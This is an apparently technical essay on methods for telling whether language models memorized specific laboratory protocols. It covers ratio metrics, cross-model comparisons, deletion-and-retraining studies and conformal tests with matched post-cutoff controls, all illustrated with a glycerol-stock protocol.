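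One way to correct for shared endings is to check whether the model would write the same ending after other openings. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, express this as a ratio:

ratio = P(ending | its own opening) ÷ average P(ending | other openings)

They estimated the average from 5,000 random passages in the training data. A sequence counts as memorized only if the model gives the ending a high probability after its own opening and the ratio is also high. In the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. In a small experiment with 50 passages, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of removing a passage from the training data and retraining the model. Such retraining is close to the ideal comparison but usually takes too much compute.

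For protocols, the other openings should also come from protocols. Hardly any passage in a random sample of web pages would lead to "Store at −80 °C", so the average would be tiny and the step would wrongly look memorized. Tiwari and colleagues note that collections full of boilerplate raise the average and lower the ratio, which is the desired effect here.

The ratio doesn't help when an ending can be worked out from its opening. Suppose a model gives "25%" a probability of 0.98 in step 6 of the glycerol protocol, where it follows from simple arithmetic, but an average of only 0.01 where other protocols state a concentration. The ratio is 98. Suppose the same model has memorized the "9" in "After 9 days" and gives it a probability of 0.90, against an average of 0.02 where other protocols state a number of days. That ratio is only 45, so the calculated ending would look more like memorization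 than the memorized one.

### Comparing models on the same item

A better control is to give the same prefix to other models. If the opening determines the ending, any competent model should be able to complete the text. Anand grouped the seven models into four families and called a flag "specific" when a model scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L and the median score of models from other families was below 0.5.

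| MATH-500 problems flagged | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all flags | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specific flags | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, all flags | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, specific flags | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the total number of flags nearly triples as the prefix gets longer, but the number of specific flags barely changes, as one would expect if the model had memorized a fixed set of problems and the additional flags came from predictable endings. The smaller Qwen2.5 model has specific flags on 3.6% to 6.4% of the problems. The share is at most 3.4% for the other five models.

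The two filters together give a rough breakdown of the 384 flags at a 60% prefix. Shared style accounts for about 81 of them, and about 116 are specific to one model or family. Neither shared style nor specific recall explains the other flags, which number at least 187, or nearly half. Most of these are probably predictable endings.

Some of the completions that the comparison removes could be text that several model families memorized. Anand's families are also not fully independent, because DeepSeek built its two distilled models on Qwen2.5-Math, and Alibaba makes both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A comparison among models from unrelated developers would avoid these ties.

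Models from different families may memorize few of the same passages. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families on the same million web passages, then gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. All three families memorized mostly simple, repetitive text, but no two families memorized any of the same passages. The overlap within a family was large. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized about 80% of what a much smaller Pythia model had. A larger or smaller version of the same model would therefore be a poor control.

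However, the web collection that Borkar and colleagues used contained no duplicate passages, whereas a popular protocol may have a dozen forks and mirrored copies. Several unrelated models could therefore memorize the same protocol, and an evaluator who compared them would mistake the memorization for ordinary predictability.

### Distilled models that no longer complete the text

The test also misses contamination. DeepSeek used a form of distillation to make its R1-Distill models, further training existing models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on text written by its larger R1 model. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. At the same prefix length, Anand found that the distilled version completed only 2.6%. For the two distilled models, specific flags ranged from 0.2% to 3.4% across all prefix lengths.

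Distillation probably didn't remove everything the original model had gained from seeing the problems. The distilled model may still solve them more easily, even though it no longer produces their exact wording. Anand calls the result consistent with a false negative rather than proof of one, because the audit didn't measure whether the distilled models still benefit from the contamination. Other later training, including short stages of reinforcement learning, can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of each problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 exactly, compared with 7.4% for the post-trained version.

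A student model also does not memorize most of what its teacher memorized. Borkar and colleagues distilled a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters into one with 1.4 billion by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities. They also trained a second small model without the teacher. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the second small model had not, and the student memorized only 18 of them. The student still predicted new text better than the second small model. Training a student on the teacher's written output instead, as DeepSeek did, passed on 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorized passages, but the number was still small.

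A distilled model might give the right reagents and times from a published source without being able to reproduce any step verbatim. The evaluator should also test the base version of the model, if one is available. If the base model completes the protocol, that would be good evidence that the source was in the training data, even if the chat model produces nothing similar.

### Three places to cut the glycerol protocol

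Anand recommends reporting results by the length of the remainder or requiring it to be at least 15 words, using at most 60% of the text as the prefix, and preferring exact match to ROUGE-L. Anand also recommends including controls in the same style from after the training cutoff, comparing with other model families, and treating a negative result as weak evidence. Cooper and colleagues go further by using controls to set a threshold with a chosen false-positive rate.

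The advice on length needs some changes for protocols. The average sentence in Kulkarni and colleagues' protocols has 13 words, so a 60% prefix leaves about five, a length at which false alarms are common. Whole protocols leave too much text to match. A 60% prefix of an average-length protocol in O'Donoghue and colleagues' dataset leaves about 256 tokens. If a model's top choice is wrong for 1% of tokens and the errors are independent, the model has an 8% chance of matching all 256. For a 50-token remainder, the length that Borkar and colleagues used, the chance is about 61%.

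Percentage cuts also land at arbitrary places. In the glycerol protocol, a prefix with 40% of the words stops at the end of step 4, one with 60% stops partway through step 6, and one with 80% stops immediately before "35 min" in step 8. It makes more sense to choose the cut based on the text that follows it.

The table compares three cuts. In each case, the prompt contains all the text before the cut. The probabilities are illustrative. The ratio is how many times more likely a model that memorized the protocol is to produce the correct text than a model that never saw it.

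| Text before the cut | Missing text | Never saw it | Memorized it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: "Incubate overnight at" | "37 °C with shaking" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Step 6: "for a final concentration of" | "25%" | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| Step 10: "After" | "9" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 45 |

If an evaluator initially thinks memorization is 50% likely, a correct completion should raise that estimate to only 54% for step 3 and 52% for step 6. Step 3 ends in boilerplate and step 6 ends in arithmetic, so greedy decoding would probably complete both correctly even if the model had never seen the page. A correct "9" in step 10 raises the estimate from 50% to 98%.

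The evaluator should also let the model continue past the "9". The text after "After" in step 10 has 20 words and includes a second arbitrary choice, the threshold of 40 colonies. If a model without access to the page has a 5% chance of also writing "40" there, its chance of getting both numbers right is about 1 in 1,000. Exact match would reject a reworded step, so it is better to check whether each number appears in the right role.

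Some numbers in a laboratory-specific step are unsuitable because a model could guess them. Step 5 says to chill the culture for 12 minutes, "swirling once after 6 min". The laboratory chose both times, but a model could easily guess that the swirl comes halfway through, so a cut before "12" is much more informative than one before "6". Reproducing "35 min" in step 8 is better evidence of memorization than reproducing the seven words "Invert the vial several times to mix", even though "35 min" is only two words long and fails Anand's 15-word rule.

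Real protocols contain many such choices. *BenchBench-Protocol* takes its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols, and notes that available reagents, access to instruments and earlier results all limit what a laboratory can do. These limits often can't be inferred from the written steps. An evaluator could compare a protocol with its forks and cut at the values that differ between them.

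The evaluator can also use the same three cuts to compare models. If four unrelated models all write "25%" in step 6, the evaluator can attribute the match to arithmetic. If only one writes "9 days" and "40 colonies", that model has probably memorized this page or a near-duplicate. If all four write them, they may all have memorized a widely copied protocol, or the choices may be less arbitrary than they seemed. To find out which, the evaluator would have to search for copies of the page and ask a microbiologist whether there is a reason to wait 9 days.

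## Models that complete text removed from their training data

When a model completes a long passage exactly, evaluators usually conclude that the passage was in its training data. The most direct check is to delete the passage, retrain the model and repeat the test. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in 2025. When they deleted only exact copies, the retrained models still completed at least 40% of the deleted passages. Much of the text the models still completed was boilerplate, which makes the result especially relevant to protocols.

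### Deleting passages and retraining

The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and collect the cases where it produces the next 25 tokens exactly.
3. Delete these 50-token passages from the training data.
4. Train a new model of the same size from scratch on the remaining text.
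5. Give the new model the same 25-token openings.

Liu and colleagues used four sizes of the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI released in 2019. They tried four filters in step 3. The weakest deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The other three deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a collected passage. The last four columns of the table give the share of passages that the retrained model still completed.

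| Parameters | Passages collected | Exact copies deleted | 20-token runs deleted | 10-token runs deleted | 5-token runs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Larger models memorized more passages, but the share of completions that survived filtering was nearly the same for all models except the smallest. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, about 61,000 completions survived the exact filter and about 1,650 survived the strictest one.

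The strictest filter discarded about 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. It could remove an even larger share of laboratory text. "At 37 °C with shaking" is longer than five tokens, so a single memorized *E. coli* protocol could make the filter delete a large share of all passages about growing bacteria. The retrained model would then have learned less about the technique, and a failed completion would no longer show that the first model had relied on one particular document.

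### Why some completions survived

To find the causes, Liu and colleagues randomly chose two surviving passages for each of the three weaker filters and searched the training data for text within 20 token edits of them. They found such text for all six. The sample is small because the search takes a lot of compute, but the longer lists of surviving passages in their paper suggest the same explanation.

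Models completed some removed text because near-duplicates of it remained in the training data. One model completed part of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution after the exact filter had removed that passage, because other pages quoted the amendment with small differences in wording or capitalization. A copy escapes the exact filter if one token in 50 differs. Two well-placed changes get a copy past the 20-token filter, five past the 10-token filter and ten past the 5-token filter.

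A fork of a protocol can stay in the training data after exact copies are removed. Suppose a developer deletes every exact copy of the glycerol protocol's step 10, but a fork has "1 vial per batch" where the original has "one vial per batch". The model can still learn the 9 days and the 40 colonies from the fork. If the fork also changed 9 days to 7, the model could not learn the 9 from it.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much such altered copies contribute to memorization. They invented 100 passages of 100 tokens each, inserted ten versions of each into public-domain books and trained a small model further on the books. They tested how well the model's predictions separated these passages from similar ones it had not seen. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a test scores a random inserted passage above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is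 chance.

The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with a single copy. With one original and nine versions that each had four tokens replaced, it was 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced in each version, it was 0.68. A fork that changes a few volumes and times could therefore reinforce memorization of the rest of a protocol almost as strongly as an exact copy.

Other removed texts that models could still complete shared only shorter sequences with the remaining training data. Many came from websites that fill a fixed template with different names. One model was given the start of an entry for Wampsville, New York, which listed a total area of 1.0 square mile. The model added the conversion to 2.6 km² and repeated both figures for the land area. It could have learned the format from entries for other towns and taken the number from the prompt.

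A buffer recipe shared between protocols would have the same effect. Phosphate-buffered saline, a salt solution for rinsing cells, commonly contains 137 mM NaCl, 2.7 mM KCl, 10 mM Na₂HPO₄ and 1.8 mM KH₂PO₄. If a developer deletes one protocol that includes this recipe, the recipe remains in many others, surrounded by different text. A model could reproduce all four concentrations without having been trained on the deleted protocol.

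The third cause was counting and similar patterns, which made up a larger share of the remaining cases as the filters became stricter. After the 5-token filter, models still continued the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of consecutive dates. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) calls this reconstruction and notes that a model can perfectly reproduce such a sequence even if it never appeared in training. The same applies to a tenfold dilution series, since almost any model will continue with 1:1,000 once a protocol has listed 1:10 and 1:100.

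A few of the remaining completions don't fit neatly into these groups. After the strictest filter, one model continued a numbered list of US presidents with the correct names and terms of office. The numbering is a pattern, but the names and dates are facts that a model can learn from many differently worded pages. The molar mass of sodium chloride, 58.44 g/mol, is a similar fact in laboratory text. Its digits look as arbitrary as "9 days", but a correct answer is no evidence of which protocol the model had seen.

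### The replication on licences and other boilerplate

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-deletion part of the experiment with the small model OLMo-2-1B. They gave a partly trained version the first 25 tokens of documents it had already processed. Many of the passages it completed were software licences, especially the Apache License, or stock text from the genealogy site Ancestry.

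Bordt and Pawelczyk sampled 1,000 of these passages and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. They replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of a sampled passage, which came to about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the training data. The same training run included nine other experiments, so they also checked that none of those put the passages back.

The new model completed 74.4% of the passages, although the paper's supplement reports only "above 60%". The original model, which was trained on the passages, didn't complete all of them at every stage of training either. Deleting the passages therefore lowered the completion rate by less than the difference between 100% and 74.4%.

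The survival rate is probably higher because of the kind of text in the sample. An Apache notice can begin with a different year or comment symbol in each file, so deleting one exact version leaves many others. The larger training set may also have contained more near-duplicates. Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't test stricter filters, so it is unclear how many completions would have survived if those variants had also been removed.

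Boilerplate steps in protocols are more like licence notices than the distinctive prose of a novel, so deleting one protocol would probably not stop a model from completing them. Liu and colleagues draw a related lesson for machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had been retrained without certain text. In their experiment, even models that were retrained without the text sometimes still wrote it.

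### Training sets with no shared n-grams

Liu and colleagues also tried to teach models a text without including any of its longer n-grams in the training data. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, which the models were very unlikely to have seen: part of a newspaper article, a social media post and part of a company blog. They made 2,000 corrupted versions of each text and used them to train Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

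One method cut the target into overlapping chunks and filled the rest with random tokens. It mostly failed with chunks of 25 tokens, though some models succeeded with chunks of 100. Replacing scattered tokens with random ones worked much better. Even the smallest model completed a target exactly after training on versions with about half the tokens replaced. Randomly switching the case of letters also generally worked, because it changes how the model splits words into tokens. Larger models tended to do better on the same corrupted data.

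An n-gram search would find no contamination in such a training set, although the versions together contain the whole text. A dishonest developer could use this method to train a model on a protocol benchmark and still report no overlap. The same effect seems much less likely to occur by accident. Liu and colleagues failed to produce it with naturally occurring text, and real forks of a protocol usually share long runs of text that a search would catch.

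Liu and colleagues suggest treating groups of similar texts as the unit of membership in the training data, instead of relying on n-gram matches. They also want developers to report other measures alongside n-gram overlap.

### The reply: near-duplicates are members

Cooper and colleagues object to the claim that the models completed text outside their training data. They count a text as part of the training data if the data contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it, such as a few token edits. By that definition, the Sixth Amendment remained in the data. The model was trained on slightly different versions of it, so its completion is ordinary memorization and not a counterexample.

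A model will continue "I love you I love you" with high probability whether or not the continuation was in its training data. Patterned text like this needs matched controls. If the controls score just as high, the completion doesn't support a claim of memorization. Cooper and colleagues treat such patterns differently from other text, so they consider it "too strong" to conclude that reproducing text is unreliable evidence of memorization.

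The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Liu and colleagues also attributed the completions of removed text to near-duplicates and simple patterns, and found no creative generalization in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their results support much of the reply. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model, replacing the exact filter with the 20-token filter cut the share of removed texts that the model still completed from 40% to 8%. This suggests that about four in five of those completions depended on text left in the training data that shared long runs of tokens with the removed text.

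But the reply doesn't fix the n-gram definition, because it replaces the choice of *n* with a choice of distance, which can also change the answer. In one analysis of 50-token passages, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits. Copies of the Sixth Amendment would probably fall within that limit, but an entry for another town, with different numbers in the same template, probably would not. The reply also applies less well to the second half of Liu and colleagues' paper, because a version with half its tokens replaced is far outside any such limit.

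The number of token edits is a poor measure of how much a change matters in a protocol. Changing "9 days" to "7 days" is a single edit, but it removes the detail an evaluator would use to identify the source. The reworded step 10 from the comparison of matching rules still points to the laboratory, although it may be more than a dozen edits from the original.

### Asking about passages instead of whole protocols

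When a protocol is mostly boilerplate, there may be no sharp answer to whether it was in the training data. Suppose the glycerol protocol's page and all its forks are absent. Thousands of documents still contain something close to step 3, and many contain step 6. An exact search for the page would find nothing, while an eight-token search would find matches in many documents. Both results would be correct, because the two searches define "in the training data" differently.

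An exact search can miss text that was certainly in the training data. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted how often passages from well-known novels appeared in two public training sets. Sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of a book typically appeared tens of times, but a 140-word paragraph usually had no exact match because the copies differed in details such as punctuation and line breaks. The average protocol in Kulkarni and colleagues' collection is about twice as long as that paragraph, so an exact search for a whole protocol would be even less reliable.

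Nik Khah therefore replaces the yes-or-no label with a count of copies. This suits protocols because step 3 might have thousands of close copies and step 10 only one, or a dozen if other users have forked the page. A single average for the protocol would hide that difference. Counts stop being useful for comparing models above about 1,000 copies, where Nik Khah found that the two training sets largely contained the same sentences because those sentences were famous. Standard laboratory steps are probably just as widespread, so it would be hard to find a capable model that wasn't trained on them.

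Whether a distinctive passage was in the training data is a clear question, though an outsider may be unable to answer it. For example, either some training document contained an instruction to test a glycerol stock after 9 days and reject batches with fewer than 40 colonies, or none did. Exact copies, forks and close paraphrases all count, because each would give the model the same two numbers for the same purposes. The answer does not depend on whether the developer searches for runs of 8 or 20 tokens, provided someone also looks for reworded versions.

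A protocol first published after a model's training cutoff may not work as a control, because most of its steps may have appeared in earlier protocols. If the model completes "Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking" in such a protocol, it may well be repeating text from its training data.

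## Calibrating a test on protocols the model cannot have seen

New protocols share most of their steps with older ones, so a model will predict much of their text well. This makes them a useful baseline. If a model predicts 99 new bacterial protocols as well as it predicts the glycerol protocol, its performance on the glycerol protocol is no evidence of memorization.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They argue that a high generation probability shows memorization only if comparable unseen text doesn't have a probability as high. A model cannot have memorized text it never saw, so a high probability for such text must have another cause, such as predictable wording or a prompt that reveals the answer.

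One published method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text. In a test on Llama 2 13B with a slightly relaxed criterion for success, the method found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but the method's success doesn't show it, because the method also succeeded on a remark the model cannot have seen.

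### Ranking a text among unseen ones

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the model, the prompts and the scoring method before looking at any scores.
2. Collect *N* matched controls, using the same rule that selected the text under test.
3. Score every text in the same way, for example by the probability of its true remainder after its prefix.
4. Count the controls that score at least as high as the text under test, and compute the conformal p-value.

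p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

The formula follows from a ranking argument. If the text under test is also a non-member, the evaluator has N + 1 scores from texts of the same kind, and the text under test is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of being among the top *K* is therefore K/(N + 1). The p-value is the text's rank divided by N + 1, so an unseen text will get a p-value of 5% or less at most 5% of the time.

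The 1 in the numerator counts the text under test. Without it, a text that outscored every one of 20 controls would get a p-value of zero, even though 20 comparisons cannot rule out chance. Ties count against a claim of memorization, which can only make the test more conservative.

The argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable. This means that if the text under test is a non-member, you couldn't tell from the values of the N + 1 scores which one belongs to it. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

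Careless selection can break this assumption. Suppose an evaluator tests a protocol because the model writes it unusually fluently, but picks the controls at random. The protocol would probably outscore most of the controls even if the model had never seen it.

### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, all of which were in the training data. The 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

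| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Members completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The first two rows use greedy decoding. The model also completed 91 of the 5,000 controls for the 10-token endings, so the p-value formula gives a floor of (1 + 91)/5,001, or 1.84%. This is the rate at which the model completes text it cannot have memorized, and it equals about 24% of the apparent memorization. Someone who tested only members would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization.

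The last two rows use the probability the model assigns to the ending instead of a yes-or-no match. Exact completions are much rarer for 50-token endings than for 10-token endings, but the longer endings give stronger evidence of memorization. Unseen 50-token endings almost never get a noticeable probability, so even a probability of about 1 in 100,000 stands out. A 10-token ending stands out only if the model is almost certain of it.

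Very short endings barely separate members from controls when the cut falls at an arbitrary place. With one token missing, the model completed 65% of members and 58% of controls. Protocol text is probably even more predictable, because 50 tokens may cover only two or three boilerplate steps. The single token "9" in step 10 of the glycerol protocol can still be informative, but only if the controls also stop right before a number that a laboratory chose freely.

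### Memorized books and extractable books

For a single long document, Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with books by the same authors that were published after the model's cutoff. They scored overlapping windows throughout each book, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token ending. The threshold for each older book was the highest score in its newer counterpart, rounded up to the next power of ten. This method does not give a false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples from a population.

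For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only one window of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, scored above its threshold, although the book was in the training data.

Most of the memorized text would never appear in practice. If each attempt produces a passage with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

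1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of generating a passage at least once takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the probability of generating it in a single attempt. If p is 10⁻²¹, that means 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorized only if it clears the threshold and a fixed procedure almost certainly generates it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable.

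In protocols, the gap between memorized and extractable text may be much smaller. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, the highest for any passage in the unseen novel. Suppose the most routine 50-token passage in a set of new protocols averages 0.9 per token. Its probability is about 0.5%, so the test can count a passage as memorized only if its probability is higher than that. Such a passage would almost certainly appear within 600 attempts. Many less probable passages may also be memorized, but the test could not distinguish them from boilerplate.

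### A test with 99 new protocols

An evaluator wants to know whether a model memorized step 10 of the glycerol protocol. The score is the probability the model assigns to "9" after "After", with all the earlier steps in the prompt. For controls, the evaluator collects 99 new protocols for handling bacteria and cuts each one just before a number that its laboratory chose freely. The scores here are illustrative.

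Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the "9" in the glycerol protocol and at most 0.71 to the correct value in any of the 99 controls. No control scores as high as the protocol, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(99 + 1), or 1%. This is the lowest p-value possible with 99 controls. Reaching 0.1% would take at least 999.

Developers of closed models don't always reveal token probabilities. Without them, the evaluator can record only whether the model completes each value correctly. If it correctly completes the "9" and 3 of the 99 control values, the p-value is (1 + 3)/100, or 4%.

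If the evaluator next tests 100 protocols at the 1% level and the model has seen none of them, the test will flag one on average. The test compares all 100 with the same 99 controls, so the false flags tend to come in groups. If there are no ties, the chance of no false flags is about 50%, and the chance of five or more is about 3%.

The 1% rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. By Cooper and colleagues' formula for independent scores without ties, about 1 in 20 sets of 99 controls would give an actual false-positive rate above 3%. The evaluator cannot tell from the scores whether their set is one of these.

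A single flag among 100 protocols is therefore weak evidence. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, the evaluator would have to test each protocol at a level of 0.05%, which requires 1,999 controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many items at once, is less strict because it limits only the expected share of flags that are false. With 99 controls and a limit of 10%, it would flag either no protocols or at least 10 of the 100. Cooper and colleagues suggest this approach for future work but didn't try it.

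### Choosing controls

Good controls for a protocol come from the same repository, cover the same technique, have a similar length and format, and first appeared after the model's training cutoff. The date of the first version matters because a repository may show a recent date for a new version of an old protocol. The prefix and the missing text should be about as long as in the protocol under test.

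The missing text in the controls should also be the same kind as the text being tested. A model that has never seen the glycerol protocol might give "25%" in step 6 a probability of 0.90, because the answer follows from arithmetic. Compared with the 99 freely chosen values above, where the highest score was 0.71, "25%" would get a p-value of 1% and look memorized. If the controls were final concentrations that a reader can calculate, many would score about as high as "25%", and the test would correctly not flag it.

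Unseen text of exactly the same kind as the text being tested is often unavailable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write a new one. They advise using a broader set of unseen text and qualifying the claim accordingly. Similarly, few people publish new protocols for an outdated technique. An evaluator could use new protocols for related techniques, but the result would show only that the model predicts the old protocol better than it predicts the new ones.

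A recent date alone can cause a mismatch, because new protocols may mention kits and instruments absent from the model's training data. Some authors also probably draft new protocols with language models, which may make the wording unusually easy for the model under test to predict.

### Removing old text from new protocols

Text published after the cutoff can contain older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, one of Cooper and colleagues' control books, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*, the book it was supposed to be a control for. Without removing these quotations, the threshold would have been far too high.

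Even a few control passages that contain text from before the cutoff can make a test miss most of the memorization in a sample. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, and 10 of them scored among the highest. At the strictest level, removing the 12 passages raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. One of the 12 was also the only control that the model completed exactly in the 50-token test, so the true floor for that test was lower than 0.04%.

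To clean the book controls, Cooper and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring passages and used Claude to search the internet for earlier sources. A person checked every passage before removal. The researchers did not remove passages merely for scoring high, because doing so would have lowered the threshold artificially.

A control protocol published after the cutoff may still contain older text, because authors copy from earlier protocols and kit manuals. An evaluator should check whether the control is a fork of another protocol, read any statement of where it came from, and search for its unusual combinations of values. If the text withheld from the model comes from a kit manual that was online before the cutoff, the evaluator can cut the protocol at a different step or discard it.

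Discarding every control that contains an older step would leave almost no controls. Cooper and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested endings of one or two tokens, and they left their controls uncleaned because nearly all such endings probably occurred somewhere in older text. For protocols, a sensible compromise is to remove copied documents and copied laboratory-specific choices but keep ordinary boilerplate. A positive result then means that the model predicts the protocol better than it predicts new protocols with the same standard steps.

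If an evaluator removed all the boilerplate from the controls but left it in the protocol under test, the controls would score too low. Steps such as "Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking" would then look memorized.

Cooper and colleagues explain that if the controls score too low, the true false-positive rate is higher than the stated one, while contaminated controls make the test more conservative. The table shows how this reasoning applies to protocols.

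| Mismatch between the controls and the protocol under test | Threshold | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Controls use newer kits or rarer techniques | Too low | False flags |
| Controls have formatting errors from file conversion | Too low | False flags |
| Controls have longer missing endings | Too low | False flags |
| Controls have shorter missing endings | Too high | Missed memorization |
| Controls contain more boilerplate | Too high | Missed memorization |
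| Controls include forks or text from old manuals | Too high | Missed memorization |

False flags are the more serious error in a dangerous-capability evaluation, so if the controls cannot match perfectly, it is safer for them to be slightly too predictable than slightly too unusual.

### Private laboratory records

Unpublished laboratory records seem like ideal controls, because a developer cannot have collected them from the web. Several recent benchmarks use such records to measure how well models solve laboratory problems. None is designed to test for memorization, but they show what private protocol text is like.

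The modified protocols behind *BenchBench-Protocol* come from Benchling, a platform where scientists record laboratory work. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the nine models, with 59.2% of the available credit, and the others scored 34.1% to 47.1%. The models had the published protocol and internet access, so only the scientist's modification was private. Recall of the published text is therefore unlikely to explain much of the score, although a model might have had access to a similar modification from another source.

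Private protocols adapted from published ones would make poor controls if an evaluator used them whole. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling co-founder Ashu Singhal describes how scientists start from a published protocol, then adjust it for their instruments, swap reagents, and tune times and concentrations. Most of the private version may be identical to the public one. If the model memorized the public version, it will also give the private version a high probability, and the threshold set from these controls will be too high.

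The modified values are more useful. Suppose another laboratory privately changes the waiting time in the glycerol protocol from 9 days to 16. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.90 and "16" a probability of 0.01 after the same prefix, the technique and format cannot explain the difference. One pair is weak evidence, because 9 days may be a more natural choice, but if the model consistently gave the published values higher probabilities across 99 such pairs, that would be good evidence of memorization.

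OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results from another private test, Labwork Bench, which measures how well a model can link changes in real laboratory protocols to their experimental outcomes. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 trained further for biology, scored 63.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI calls the data "proprietary and thus uncontaminated".

That conclusion doesn't follow from ownership alone. In an interview with R&D World, Yunyun Wang of OpenAI said the test is based on changes scientists made to protocols, so the original protocols may be public. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also received additional training on life-science data, and the claim depends on OpenAI having kept the test records out of that data. The higher score may still reflect better reasoning about experiments.

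OpenAI describes a more careful method for building TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 protocols with three questions each. Scientists wrote down procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to alter several steps significantly. This makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. But if a scientist alters three of a protocol's ten steps, the other seven may still match the published version, so the whole protocol would not be a clean control.

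Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) are more cautious in *LabBench*, which has 20 tasks from drug discovery and genomics records. They consider the data unlikely to be recalled from the open internet. Each task gives an AI agent the records that existed when a laboratory had to choose its next experiment, but withholds the laboratory's decision. The withheld decisions are not written as protocol steps, so they could serve as controls only for other decisions of the same kind.

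Private records can also differ from published protocols in style. A scientist might write "o/n 37C, shake" in a notebook where a published protocol has "Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking". A model would probably assign the notebook version a lower probability, which would lower the threshold and cause false flags. Controls whose content is too similar to published protocols cause the opposite error. The evaluator can rewrite private records in the repository's format, but must not use the model under test, because it might produce wording to which it assigns an especially high probability.

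### Discounting endings that fit many openings

Tiwari and colleagues' prior-aware metric is an alternative that needs no unseen protocols. It is the ratio that discounts endings that are likely after many openings. In one test, they used 1,000 passages that each occurred only once in the training data. By their measure, about 40% of the passages the model was likely to produce had common endings. A protocol that exists in only one copy can likewise contain a lot of text that a model would write without having seen the protocol.

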